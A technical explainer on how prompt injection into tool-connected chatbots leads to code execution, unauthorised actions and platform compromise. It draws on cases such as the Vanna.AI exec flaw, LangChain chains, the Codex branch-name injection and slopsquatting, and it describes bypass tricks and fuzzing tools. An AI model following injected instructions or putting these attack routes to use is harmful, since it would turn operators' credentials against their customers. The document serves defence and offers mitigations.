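# Code Execution and Platform Compromise Through AI Chatbots Connected to Backend Systems

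## How a chatbot connected to backend systems turns text into actions

A chatbot connected to backend systems can hold a conversation and act on other software. It can look up a database record, change an account, fetch a web page or run a short program. Companies use such chatbots for customer support, data analysis and office work. A large language model writes the text, and ordinary software around the model carries out the actions. Because the model's output determines what that software does, a message from anyone who can reach the chat window can lead to a refund, a database query or running code. Security engineers call it remote code execution when an outsider can run code of their choice on someone else's computer, and platform compromise when the outsider reaches the shared service on which many companies' chatbots run.

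An online kitchenware shop, for example, might have a support assistant that can look up orders, issue refunds, fetch web pages such as a manufacturer's recall notice, and run Python code on files that customers upload. A café owner could upload a spreadsheet of a year's deliveries and have the assistant work out which boxes never arrived.

### The parts, and one harmless request

The model in this assistant takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It has no connection to the order database and holds no password. In its standing instructions, called the system prompt, the shop tells it to be polite, refund damaged goods and pass anything above £100 to a person. Ordinary software called the orchestrator sends the model text, reads its output and carries out the actions it requests. Each of those actions is a tool, a function in the software with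 a name, a description and a list of arguments. The tools connect to the backend systems, here the order database and a payment service, which the orchestrator accesses with the shop's credentials.

Suppose a logged-in customer writes that the kettle in order 4471 arrived cracked and asks for the money back.

1. The orchestrator joins the standing instructions, the descriptions of the four tools, the conversation so far and the new message into one text, and sends it to the model.
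2. The model produces a tool call: a structured request that the orchestrator run a function. This one names the order look-up and gives 4471 as its argument.
3. The orchestrator runs the query with the shop's database password and gets back a record: one kettle, £38, delivered on Tuesday.
4. The orchestrator adds the record to the text and sends the whole of it to the model again.
5. The model produces a second tool call, this time for a refund. The orchestrator forwards it to the payment service with the shop's access token, a digital credential that lets software act in another system without a password.
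6. The payment service confirms, the orchestrator adds the confirmation to the text, and the model writes the sentence that the customer reads. It contains no further tool call, so the loop ends.

Two developer guides, OpenAI's *Function calling* and Anthropic's *How tool use works*, describe this same loop. "The model never runs anything on its own," Anthropic writes. That is true, but it offers little protection in the simplest designs, where the orchestrator runs whatever call the model produces. The payment service receives a valid token from the shop and cannot tell whether a genuine customer complaint or a trick led to the request.

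Small choices in a tool's design determine how much the model's text controls. If a refund function takes an order number as an argument, the text in the conversation determines whose order gets refunded. OpenAI advises developers to leave out any argument whose value their code already has. In its example, the refund function takes no order number, and the application supplies the number from the page the customer was on. OpenAI gives this advice to make tool calls more accurate, but following it also prevents an attacker from using the conversation to choose which order is refunded.

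It also matters whose computers a tool runs on. The order look-up and the refund run on the shop's computers because the shop holds the credentials. Web fetching and Python can run on either the shop's computers or Anthropic's. Anthropic offers both as services on its own servers, and the shop's developers only have to switch them on and read the results. Anthropic also publishes ready-made descriptions for other tools, including a shell (a program that executes typed commands). The shell's commands run on the shop's machine, though a developer can easily assume otherwise because Anthropic wrote the description. Whoever runs customers' code should run it in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep code from reaching other systems and data.

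### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types it into the chat, for instance by posing as a manager who has approved a refund. In the indirect form, the attacker hides it in content the model will process later, such as a web page the assistant fetches, an uploaded spreadsheet or the delivery note on an order.

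The two forms differ in whose permissions the attacker gets. An attacker who types into the chat uses their own session, so any check on who is logged in still applies to them. An attacker who hides text in material the assistant reads doesn't need to open the chat at all. The assistant processes that text in the session of another customer, or of an employee who asks it to summarise the week's complaints, and makes the resulting tool calls with that person's permissions.

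Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the person attacking a model was the person talking to it. Greshake and colleagues instead planted instructions in material that applications would retrieve on their own, and demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they had built around GPT-4. They listed several delivery routes: a public page that a search brings up, an email that an assistant processes on arrival, a snippet that a user copies and pastes without reading, and a short first instruction that has the model fetch a longer one. They also described processing retrieved text in such an application as analogous to executing arbitrary code, a comparison that much later work builds on.

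Some attacks on a chatbot need no injection. Under its standing instructions, the shop's assistant runs Python for any customer who asks, so a stranger can run their own code in the sandbox just by requesting it.

### Why the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Older software has a related problem called SQL injection. An attacker types a fragment of database language into a web form, and a careless application pastes it into a query, which the database then executes. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database can never interpret the input as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent. The model receives the orchestrator's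 joined text as a single sequence of tokens and only predicts the next token. In his example, a candidate applies to a recruiter who uses a tool to score CVs, and hides a line in the CV telling the tool to approve it. Nothing inside the model marks that line as material to score rather than an instruction to follow.

Developers put special tokens into the sequence to mark where the standing instructions end and where a tool's output begins, and model companies train their models to give the instructions more weight than the tool output. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates such delimiters and labels as useful but not a hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) investigated why. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for each role (user, tool output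 and so on) and trained a simple classifier to recognise which marker was in force from the model's internal activations alone. Then they put text written by real users inside the marker for tool output. If the markers governed the model's processing, the classifier should have reported tool output, but it reported 76–88% "user" across four models because the style of the text outweighed the marker.

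The same measure predicted whether attacks worked. Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise web pages that hid an instruction to send out a private file, and varied only the framing around that instruction. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the classifier measured the least resemblance to a user and 70% where it measured the most. They tested four mid-sized models, so the exact percentages may not hold for the largest systems.

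A mathematical argument points the same way. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, ask how well any method could tell trusted from untrusted text by examining the model's internal representations. If the two kinds are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

P = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It is 1 when they never overlap and 0 when they coincide. At 0, the best method does no better than a coin toss; at 0.98, it errs once in a hundred cases. The error vanishes only when there is no overlap whatever. For the vectors that stand for single words, overlap is certain, since "please" and "refund" occur in instructions and in customers' messages alike and get the same vector in both. For the representations deeper in the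 model, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap instead of proving it, and a critic could fairly press them there. The measurements by Ye and colleagues suggest that the assumption holds, at least in the models they probed.

Finite training also cannot cover the endless ways of encoding one message. Pant and colleagues conclude from these two points that no defence working solely inside the shared pipeline can guarantee perfect prevention. They compare the situation to buffer overflows, which arise because computers keep programs and data in the same memory, and which took engineers about three decades of layered defences to contain. Their theorem does not give the failure rate. It also does not cover designs in which something other than the model authorises the action, such as an orchestrator that independently checks whether the customer owns the order.

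The success rate of injection varies widely, and the best models improved markedly in 2026. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic recorded no successful attack on its Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, and on a more general test from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the preceding model. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that covers many model families, including old and small models, an AI judge counted 19.6% of attack runs as compromises and a rule-based check counted 15.4%. A shop can therefore lower its risk considerably by choosing its model well. But a public chat window lets an attacker try again with almost no effort, and a benchmark contains only the attacks its builders thought of. Gavish (2026), who works on the Google team that defends the company's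 office products against indirect injection, calls it "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on" in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*.

### The confused deputy

If the model will sometimes follow the wrong person's instructions, the damage depends on what the model is authorized to do. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to use it for them. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. When one customer named the billing file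 as the destination for the debugging output, the compiler wrote over it and the billing information was lost.

Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when the compiler received the extra permission. From then on, the compiler held authority from both the operators and the customer but had no way to specify which it was using. The shop's assistant has the same problem because it works for the customer in the chat while holding the shop's payment token. A team that adds a refund tool to a harmless question-answering bot is doing what the operators did when they gave the compiler its extra permission. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it, so that the compiler could never use the operators' authority to write to a file the customer named.

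David C accepts the comparison, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable", whereas engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy. He says designers should therefore plan for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

### Four levels of compromise

What that worst case involves depends on where the text takes effect. Engineers call this point a sink. It can be a code interpreter, a shell, a database engine, or a template renderer, which fills in the blanks of a prepared page. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) find that the model usually carries an attacker's influence to sinks that were already dangerous, rather than creating a new flaw. Greshake and colleagues had noted in 2023 that attackers could gain different levels of access this way. For a chatbot like the shop's, it helps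 to distinguish four levels.

At level 1, the attacker's code runs in a sandbox that the operator destroys after the session. This is the shop assistant's normal service, and by itself it gives the attacker little beyond some free computing time and the files from that session. The attacker gains more if somebody left an access token in the sandbox, or if the sandbox allows outbound network traffic (egress), which the attacker can use to send data out or probe other machines.

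Level 2 consists of unauthorised backend actions, without any foreign code. The attacker can do whatever the chatbot's tools allow, such as getting refunds for goods that arrived intact or reading the names and addresses on other people's orders. Every component may run exactly as its programmers wrote it, so a search for malicious code can easily miss this level. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026), published by this week in security, reports that strangers had Meta's support chatbot send them password-reset links for other people's accounts, affecting at least 20,225 Instagram users.

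At level 3, the attacker runs code on the application's own server, where the orchestrator also runs. In one documented route, the application passes the model's reply to a template renderer as if it were a template, and the renderer executes any commands in it. In another, a tool builds an operating-system command from the model's arguments. The attacker can then read the database password and the payment token, see other customers' conversations, and call the payment service directly, bypassing every check in the orchestrator. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) traces the two middle levels to separate weaknesses. Unauthorised actions come from giving the model too much agency, and code execution comes from careless handling of its output, so fixing one weakness may leave the other open.

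A level 4 attack reaches beyond the shop. Many companies rent their chatbot, or the systems it runs on, from a provider that serves thousands of others. Each company is a tenant, or customer, of this shared service and should not be able to reach other tenants' data. The attacker can read that data or control parts of the provider's platform, including the credentials that tenants have stored there.

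An attacker does not have to go through these levels in order. If the shop uses its provider's Python service, code that escapes the sandbox runs on the provider's machines, and the attack moves from level 1 towards level 4 without touching the shop's server. A faulty template renderer leads straight to level 3 with no sandbox involved. A token left in the sandbox lets an attacker move from level 1 to level 2. An intruder who reaches level 4 may move back down to issue refunds at many shops at once. A higher level also does not always mean more damage. A refund tool without a spending limit can cost a shop more at level 2 than a level 3 break-in on a server that holds only a read-only password to the product catalogue.

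## Finding the places where chat text can become running code

How far an attacker gets depends on the sinks behind the chatbot, which are the places where a program runs code, starts a command or queries a database. The person securing the chatbot has to find them all. It is easier to start from the sinks, because a program has a finite number of them, and trace each one's input back to its source. Following messages inwards from the chat window works badly because the model may answer any message with a call to any tool, and some harmful text never goes through the chat window.

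### Tracing backwards from a sink

The first step is to list every function in the kitchenware shop's assistant that runs a string as a program, starts an operating-system command, queries a database, renders a template, requests a web address or accesses a file, along with every page that displays the model's output in a browser. The list has to cover the libraries the assistant uses as well as the shop's own code, because installing a library can add sinks that the shop's developers didn't write.

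For each sink, the engineer then traces the value that reaches it back to its source, which is either something the programmers set in advance or something an outsider can influence. Programmers call this taint analysis, and they treat every value that outsiders' text flows into as tainted. For a chatbot, that text includes everything that could carry a direct or indirect prompt injection.

It also includes whatever the model writes. *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, advises developers to treat all model output as potentially malicious and as under the control of anyone who could put text into the prompt. This saves a lot of work, because once a trace reaches the model, the engineer only needs to know who could have contributed to the prompt and doesn't have to guess how the model would respond.

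Most existing analysis tools follow data from a web request to a query or a command. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agent software that people run on their own machines, argues that these analysis tools must also follow data across the boundaries between prompt, model and tool. It also proposes recording tool-call arguments, file accesses and network destinations during typical runs, because source code alone does not contain every fact an auditor needs.

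The shop then has to decide what to do with each sink that outsiders can reach. It can remove the sink if nobody would miss the feature, or replace it with a fixed operation, in which programmers write the query or command in advance and the model supplies only a few values that the orchestrator checks. If the feature exists to run arbitrary code, as the Python service for customers' spreadsheets does, the shop can only isolate it.

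Most sinks are harmless, which is why the tracing matters. Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, illustrates this with three tools that contain the same command-execution line, so a search for that line would report all three as equally dangerous. In the first, the model's argument goes straight into the command. In the second, the program overwrites the argument with a constant before the command runs, so nothing an outsider writes can reach the command. The third passes the argument on, but only after checking it against a list of permitted values.

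Cui's analysis program found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 open-source agent projects. It linked 41% of them to an outside source and detected a possible safeguard around 13%. Neither figure is a count of vulnerabilities, because a safeguard may be leaky and the program follows data mainly within a local stretch of code, so it can miss longer routes. When Cui examined 22 cases closely enough to reproduce them, 20 had working safeguards, one was a confirmed vulnerability and one was awaiting disclosure. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes a similar tool that reduces the confidence assigned to a warning to a fifth of its original value when it finds a recognised check on the path. Human reviewers could reasonably do the same, treating a check as a reason to suspect a sink less, though they would still need to read the check.

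### Vanna.AI: from a question to a query to a program

Vanna.AI is a Python library that lets people question a database in ordinary language. One of its flaws, CVE-2024-5565, is a good exercise in tracing because the dangerous sink was in the feature that draws charts, rather than in the more obvious SQL queries. JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) recounts how the security company's researchers were looking for SQL injection and were surprised to find this worse flaw. A request went through the library in five stages.

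1. A user asked a question, for instance which product drew the most complaints in June.
2. Vanna put the question into a prompt, and the model wrote a database query.
3. Vanna ran the query and received a table of results.
4. Vanna sent the model another prompt, containing the original question, the query and a description of the table's columns, and asked for Python code that would draw a chart.
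5. Vanna handed the model's reply to `exec`, Python's function for running a string as a program.

Tracing the input to `exec` backward leads first to the model's reply, which is the chart code, and then to the prompt, which contains the user's question word for word. Anyone who could ask a question could therefore influence a program that ran with all the application's permissions, which is level 3 of the four levels of compromise. Charts were on by default, so a developer who only wanted database answers got the interpreter as well.

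The database stage blocked a simple attack by accident. When JFrog's researchers told the model to ignore its instructions, it replied in prose, which the database rejected as invalid SQL, and the process stopped. They got through by making the instruction part of a valid query. The database checked only whether the query was well formed, and a well-formed query can carry any text into the next prompt.

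The maintainer responded to JFrog's report by publishing a guide to hardening the library, which leaves each company that has built on it to decide how to secure its own system. A shop that used Vanna to show managers complaint figures could switch the charts off. It could also keep the charts but stop running code written by the model. The model would instead pick a chart type from a short list and name two columns, and ordinary code would check those choices and draw the chart. Managers would lose the unusual charts, but an injected instruction could at worst produce a misleading chart. If managers insisted on keeping the unusual charts, the model's code would have to run in a sandbox without access to the database password.

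### LangChain's early components

Vanna repeated a pattern that was more than a year old. LangChain, a popular open-source library for building applications around language models, included ready-made components called chains. One chain, `llm_math`, answered mathematical questions. Language models of the time were poor at arithmetic, so the chain had the model translate the question into Python and then ran the code. Another, PALChain, had the model write a short program to solve a word problem, and ran that too.

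The developers evidently expected that a prompt about mathematics would produce only mathematical code. NVIDIA's team showed that a user who entered an instruction instead of a math problem could make the model repeat code of the user's choice, which the chain then executed. The team found two more chains that acted on the model's output in the same way. One built web requests from it, so an outsider could make the server fetch addresses that only the server could reach (server-side request forgery). The other ran database queries that the model wrote. In all three, the programmers treated the model as a trusted component, when everything that received its output should have treated that output as untrusted.

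A third party publicly reported the flaw in `llm_math` on 30 January 2023, and two more reports followed in February. LangChain fixed that particular exploit in version 0.0.141 and later removed the vulnerable chains from its core library, moving risky components to a separate package, `langchain_experimental`. NVIDIA recommended that developers who still needed the functions write their own, with strictly parameterised calls to outside services. For arithmetic, that could mean a calculator that accepts only numbers and operators.

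Moving a sink to another package warns developers about it but doesn't make it safe. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists known vulnerabilities of this kind, including ten code-injection entries for LangChain itself and one from 2024 for the experimental package. A team that inherits an older chatbot should check which version of the library it runs and whether its code still imports these chains.

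### LLMSmith: how many applications had such a path

The LangChain and Vanna flaws were found one at a time. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents LLMSmith, a system that searches for such flaws systematically, first in the frameworks that developers build on and then in finished applications.

The researchers analyzed the frameworks statically, meaning they examined the source code without running it. LLMSmith started from three Python functions, two that run strings as code and one that starts commands. It searched for files that mentioned one of these, identified the function that made each call, and then searched for that function's callers, repeating until it reached a function that application developers use directly. Because it read only the files it needed, it analyzed 11 frameworks in under a minute. PyCG, a general tool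 that maps all the calls in a program, had produced no results for the two largest frameworks after 24 hours. LLMSmith found 51 chains of calls but did not track whether an outsider controlled the data in them. The researchers checked that by hand and found that 44 could lead to arbitrary code execution.

The team found 20 vulnerabilities in the 11 frameworks. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one let an attacker read and write files. Framework developers confirmed 17, and 13 received CVE numbers. A 2023 preprint of the work reports 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks, because the team added five frameworks before the conference version.

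They then collected 51 web applications likely to use the vulnerable functions, 24 with public source code and 27 without, and tested each in stages. They first checked that the application worked. Then they checked whether it ran code, since a model can produce plausible output without running the program. They asked for results that a model could hardly produce unaided, such as the cryptographic hash of a random string, and required two correct answers out of three. Next they requested a harmless system command. If that failed, they tried again with wording meant to override the application's instructions, or with code meant to get around its filters. The last stages tested whether the machine could reach the internet and whether an intruder could keep control of it.

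Attacks succeeded against 17 of the 51 applications, 16 through remote code execution and one through SQL injection. Attackers could take lasting control of the server in 14 applications and get full administrator rights in four. Seven of the 16 remote code execution attacks needed only a plain request, with no tricks to bypass instructions or filters.

One in three is an alarming figure, but it is not the rate for chatbots in general, because the researchers picked applications that probably used vulnerable frameworks. Of the 34 applications where the attack failed, 13 had crashed or stopped working and ten more could not run code. Excluding these 23 leaves 28 applications, of which 17 (61%) were exploited. Applications with public source code were exploitable far more often than the others (58% against 11%). Some of that gap probably reflects how the team found the two groups, since nine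 of the applications without public source code couldn't run code. The 2023 preprint already contains these results, so they describe early and often experimental software running on that year's models.

Only two of the 51 applications had a protection that the researchers could identify as the reason their attacks failed. Both ran the model's code in the visitor's own browser instead of on the server, so an attacker who injects code there attacks mainly their own computer. Liu, Deng and colleagues note that this approach slows the first visit and restricts the choice of Python libraries. Those drawbacks may well be acceptable for a business that only needs sums over a spreadsheet.

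### What later tools added

A chain of calls can exist even if no outsider can send data along it. LLMSmith's makers handled this weakness by hand, and *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses it with AgentFuzz, a tool that uses fuzzing. Fuzzing gives a program many varied inputs while the tester watches for a failure. Traditional fuzzers alter inputs almost at random, which is useless against a chatbot because nonsense will not make a model call the right tool.

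AgentFuzz instead starts from a sink and reads the names of the functions that lead to it, which usually describe what they do. A language model uses those names to write an ordinary request that should trigger the functions. AgentFuzz sends the request, checks how close the program came to the sink, and revises the request's wording or data accordingly. When a request reaches the sink, AgentFuzz adds a harmless marker to it and checks whether the marker arrives intact.

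The team ran it on 20 widely used open-source agents. It identified 828 places where the agents called a sensitive function and found 34 exploitable vulnerabilities in 14 of the agents, with no false alarms. One was in a search tool whose name suggested that it checked permissions, but which passed part of the search text to a Python function that evaluates code.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues also read the code around a random sample of 83 sinks that AgentFuzz had cleared. In 78, the user had no control over the data. Four had strict checks, such as accepting only whole numbers. One was a vulnerability that AgentFuzz had missed, in which the agent stored the attacker's text during one exchange and used it in the next. Testers who send one message at a time will not find such flaws. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) extends the fuzzing approach to workflows in which data passes through several tools.

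When the same team ran LLMSmith on these 20 agents, it found 10 of the real vulnerabilities and raised 332 false alarms. It missed 16 vulnerabilities because its list contained only three dangerous functions, and another nine because Python function calls are often resolved only at run time. LLMSmith had done well on frameworks, probably because their functions are designed to accept whatever the developer passes in, whereas a finished application has already fixed most of those values.

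He and colleagues returned to static analysis to examine more projects. Their tool, TaintP2X, treats the model's output as untrusted. It recognises 97 standard ways of calling a model and 236 sinks, and uses another language model to discard paths where the prompt is fixed or a check is adequate. Among 4,772 public projects that contained both a model call and a sensitive function, they report 101 dangerous paths in 75 projects. Of these, 74 ended in running code or commands, 15 in file access, nine in web requests, two in emails and one in a database. Developers had confirmed only seven by publication, so the 101 are better read as strong suspicions.

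Each new tool outperforms the older ones in its own makers' tests. On a set of 35 known vulnerabilities, TaintP2X found 27, LLMSmith 17 and AgentFuzz only seven, even though AgentFuzz had easily outperformed LLMSmith in the earlier comparison. AgentFuzz needs a running application to send messages to, and many entries in the set were libraries. A static search can therefore give a company a list of suspected vulnerabilities with little effort, and a fuzzer can then show which of them an attacker could reach in its deployed assistant.

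The AgentFuzz paper also found that developers of these agents often protected a sink with an instruction to the model, whereas developers of ordinary web software use code that admits only permitted values. Microsoft's TaskWeaver, for example, told its model to reject requests that contained potential security risks. In tests with GPT-4o, confirming 14 of the 34 vulnerabilities required requests worded to overcome the model's instructions or caution, and simple, well-known phrasings were enough each time. A 2026 model would refuse more of these requests, but its refusals still can't replace a check that the program runs every time.

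### Whether the model carries an old flaw or creates a new one

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian published a taxonomy in August 2026 that sorts these paths by sink. They call the whole class "LLM-mediated web attacks" and use the taxonomy to support their view that the model is usually a new route to an old flaw. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) interprets the earlier research similarly, as evidence that models may become a new source of untrusted input for existing sinks. If that is right, defenders can rely mainly on fixes known for decades. This view holds better for some sinks than for others.

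*Templates.* Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian take the documented case from the AgentFuzz study. It is the level 3 route in which an application treats the model's reply as a template. Text typed into a web form would have done the same damage if the application had handled it the same way. The standard fix also works here unchanged. Programmers write the template, and the model's reply only fills a blank in it.

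A tool for managing Amazon's cloud services, which a model could call through the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for connecting models to tools), built shell commands unsafely, so a crafted argument could append an attacker's command (CVE-2025-5277). Such a tool often runs on a developer's own machine, where an outsider can't contact it. But the outsider could hide an instruction in a file of a shared code project, and the developer's assistant would read the file and call the tool. This type of flaw is old, but the model made it reachable from outside, so a team can no longer dismiss a weakness in an internal tool on the grounds that only trusted staff can use it.

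*Browsers.* If a website inserts someone's text into a page without marking it as plain text, a visitor's browser may run any script the text contains. Researchers demonstrated this on the chat page of the Chinese model company DeepSeek. They gave the model an encoded script and had it return only the decoded version, which the page then displayed as active content. A filter on incoming messages would have received only harmless-looking characters. The standard remedy, converting text so that the browser displays it and never executes it, also works here if the website applies it to the model's output as well as the user's input.

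Parameterised queries protect a command that a programmer wrote in advance, so they do not help when the model writes the entire query. In the case that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe, a chatbot had permission to run any statement on every table, and a user could ask in plain English for the contents of the users table. The resulting query was ordinary SQL. Prompt injection bypassed instructions that forbade changes to the data. An attacker could also store a misleading record that the model later read as an instruction, causing it to tell another user that no job vacancies existed.

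The shop can avoid this by going back to fixed queries for the questions customers ask. If it lets the model write queries freely, it has to rely on the database account's permissions for protection, because parameters only keep user input separate from a fixed query, and here the model writes the whole query.

The taxonomy leaves out the largest group of cases, applications that run code written by the model. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian exclude these because, they say, this isn't a traditional web vulnerability and others have studied it. Code and commands account for 74 of the 101 paths that He and colleagues reported, and for nearly all of LLMSmith's findings. "Usually" is therefore true of the classes that the taxonomy covers, but we can infer little from that about how often it is true across all chatbots.

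Vanna's developers added `exec` to a charting feature because they had a model to write the charts, and LangChain's developers built its mathematics chain for the same reason. The traditional advice is not to run untrusted code at all, but these features depend on doing so. Their developers can either give up the features' generality or isolate the code.

The taxonomy openly mixes cases backed by different levels of evidence. The four sinks above rest on documented incidents or demonstrations, as does the case of a chatbot that disclosed strangers' delivery addresses to anyone who supplied an order number. Three further classes are constructed by analogy: unsafe XML files, forged requests that plant false memories in an assistant, and server-side request forgery, which was tested in a purpose-built ticket application called TicketOracle. Unlike a classic forged request, a planted memory can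 lie unused until the model retrieves it in a later, unrelated conversation.

### The Codex flaw: a route around the model

Unlike the paths described so far, one in OpenAI's Codex did not go through the model. Codex is a coding agent that works on software projects stored on GitHub, a site where programmers keep and share code. For each task, it starts a container, a small isolated environment, and copies the project into it. A project can have several branches, which are parallel versions that programmers name themselves.

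When a user started a task, Codex sent its servers a request that included the branch name, according to TechNadu's *OpenAI Codex Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Credentials via Command Injection*. While preparing the container, the servers used that name in a shell command without properly checking it. In a shell, certain characters end one command and start another, so a branch name containing them could run an attacker's commands before the model had done anything.

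The container also held an access token for the user's GitHub account, because Codex needed one to copy the project. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) describes how researchers at the security company BeyondTrust extracted the token and showed they could retrieve it through the task's output or over the network. An attacker with access to a shared project could plant a malicious branch name and steal tokens from several of the people working on it. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* adds that the researchers used unusual Unicode characters to hide the commands from users of the interface.

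OpenAI has since fixed the flaw by improving input validation, escaping special characters before they reach the shell, and reducing the tokens' permissions and lifetime. The token restrictions also limit the damage from any similar mistake. The container had kept the attacker's code away from other machines, but the token inside it gave access to the user's GitHub account.

A reviewer who started from the shell command and traced each part to its source would have reached the branch name in a few steps. Even complete resistance to prompt injection would not have helped, and neither would a test that sent hostile messages to the chat window. Every chatbot has inputs like the branch name. The shop's include the names of uploaded files, which the assistant might pass to a command that converts old spreadsheet formats.

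### A sink table for the shop assistant

The shop's engineers can record the tracing results in a table with one row per sink. The table below assumes that the shop has added confirmation emails, file conversion and a chart of complaints for its managers.

| Sink | Outside text that can reach it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Python interpreter for uploaded files | The customer's request; text in the spreadsheet | Isolate. Running code is the service, so keep passwords and tokens out of the sandbox. |
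| Shell command that converts old spreadsheets | The file's name, without passing through the model | Replace. Give each upload a name that the shop generates, and call a conversion library directly. |
| Program that draws the managers' complaint charts | Customers' complaints; the manager's question | Replace. Let the model choose a chart type and columns from a list. |
| Order database | The order number in the model's tool call | Replace. Use a fixed, parameterised query, with the customer's identity taken from the login. |
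| Refund request to the payment service | The conversation; delivery notes; fetched pages | Replace. The orchestrator supplies the order number and checks the owner and the amount. |
| Web fetcher | The address in the tool call; links on fetched pages | Replace. Fetch only from listed manufacturers' sites, and refuse internal addresses. |
| Template renderer for confirmation emails | The model's reply; the customer's name | Replace. Programmers write the template, and outside text only fills its blanks. |
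| Chat page in the customer's browser | The model's reply, including text it copied from elsewhere | Replace. Display the reply as text, and never as active content. |
| Unused chains in an old copy of LangChain | Any message that the old code still accepts | Remove. Delete the code that imports them and update the library. |

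## Checking the outside code that a chatbot fetches or installs

Tracing every sink back to its source covers only the code already on the shop's machines. If the assistant can bring in more code while it works, the sink table may be out of date by the next request. Suppose the café owner uploads deliveries in an old file format that none of the installed Python libraries can open. The model might look up the format on the web, download a converter, install a package, or ask for an extension that handles such files. Outside code starts to run at a different point in each case, though developers loosely call them all "fetching".

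### When fetching becomes running

Reading a web page runs no code on the shop's computers if the fetcher only extracts the text. But that text goes into the prompt, so an indirect prompt injection in the page can still lead the assistant to run code if it has a shell or a Python interpreter.

A downloaded file does nothing until a program opens or runs it, but with coding agents that often happens immediately. An agent that copies a repository (a project's shared folder of code) may then read the setup instructions inside and carry them out.

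A package is a bundle of reusable code. A program called a package manager downloads it from a public registry, along with every other package it depends on. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, whose standard package manager is also called npm. Packages can contain install scripts, which run during installation, before any program uses the package and usually before anyone has looked at it. Legitimate packages use these scripts to compile parts for the local machine. GitHub, which owns npm, announced in *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) that the new version would run a dependency's install scripts only if the project explicitly allowed them. The Hacker News (2026) confirmed that v12 was released with that default. Another package manager, pnpm, had made the same change eighteen months earlier, according to Robert, a blogger who checked the dates in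 the registry.

Switching off install scripts does not block all malicious code. GitHub warned in *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) that a dependency fetched from a Git repository could include a settings file that changed which program npm ran as Git, allowing code to run during installation even with scripts off. npm 12 therefore also refuses dependencies from Git repositories and arbitrary web addresses by default. A malicious package can also run its code when a program loads it, without using an install script.

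The two main kinds of extension are skills and tool servers. A skill is a folder containing a file of written instructions, and sometimes scripts, for one task. The agent first sees only the skill's name and description, and loads the full instructions when it selects the skill. From then on, the skill's author is giving the agent instructions. A tool server is a separate program that offers tools to the model and runs for as long as it stays connected. A tool server can be dangerous even if its author meant no harm. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Cline package* describes a helper server for the coding tool Cline that accepted connections from any website open in the developer's browser. Such a site could read the agent's chat messages and insert prompts, which led to remote code execution.

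### How an attacker influences the choice

The simplest way to get a chatbot to install malicious code is prompt injection, such as a line in a web page or support ticket claiming that a package must be installed before the task can continue. Other methods target what the model finds or remembers instead of the user's conversation. An attacker can register a package whose name differs from a popular one's by a letter or so, or put malicious instructions in a repository that agents are likely to copy. An attacker can also register a package name that models tend to invent, a technique security researchers call slopsquatting.

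*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) is the main early study of invented package names. It tested 16 models on programming tasks. Half of the tasks came from Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, and a model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The 16 models produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. The researchers collected package names from the install commands in each sample. They also asked each model twice which packages were needed, once showing it the code and once showing only the task. They counted any name missing from the registries' January 2024 lists as invented.

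Of the 2.23 million package names the models produced, 19.7% were invented, with 205,474 different names among them. The rate was 5.2% for OpenAI's commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. An attacker needs names that come up again, so the team took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Most of the invented names (81%) were each produced by only one model. A filter for spelling mistakes would have caught few of them, since only 13.4% were within two characters of a real package's name.

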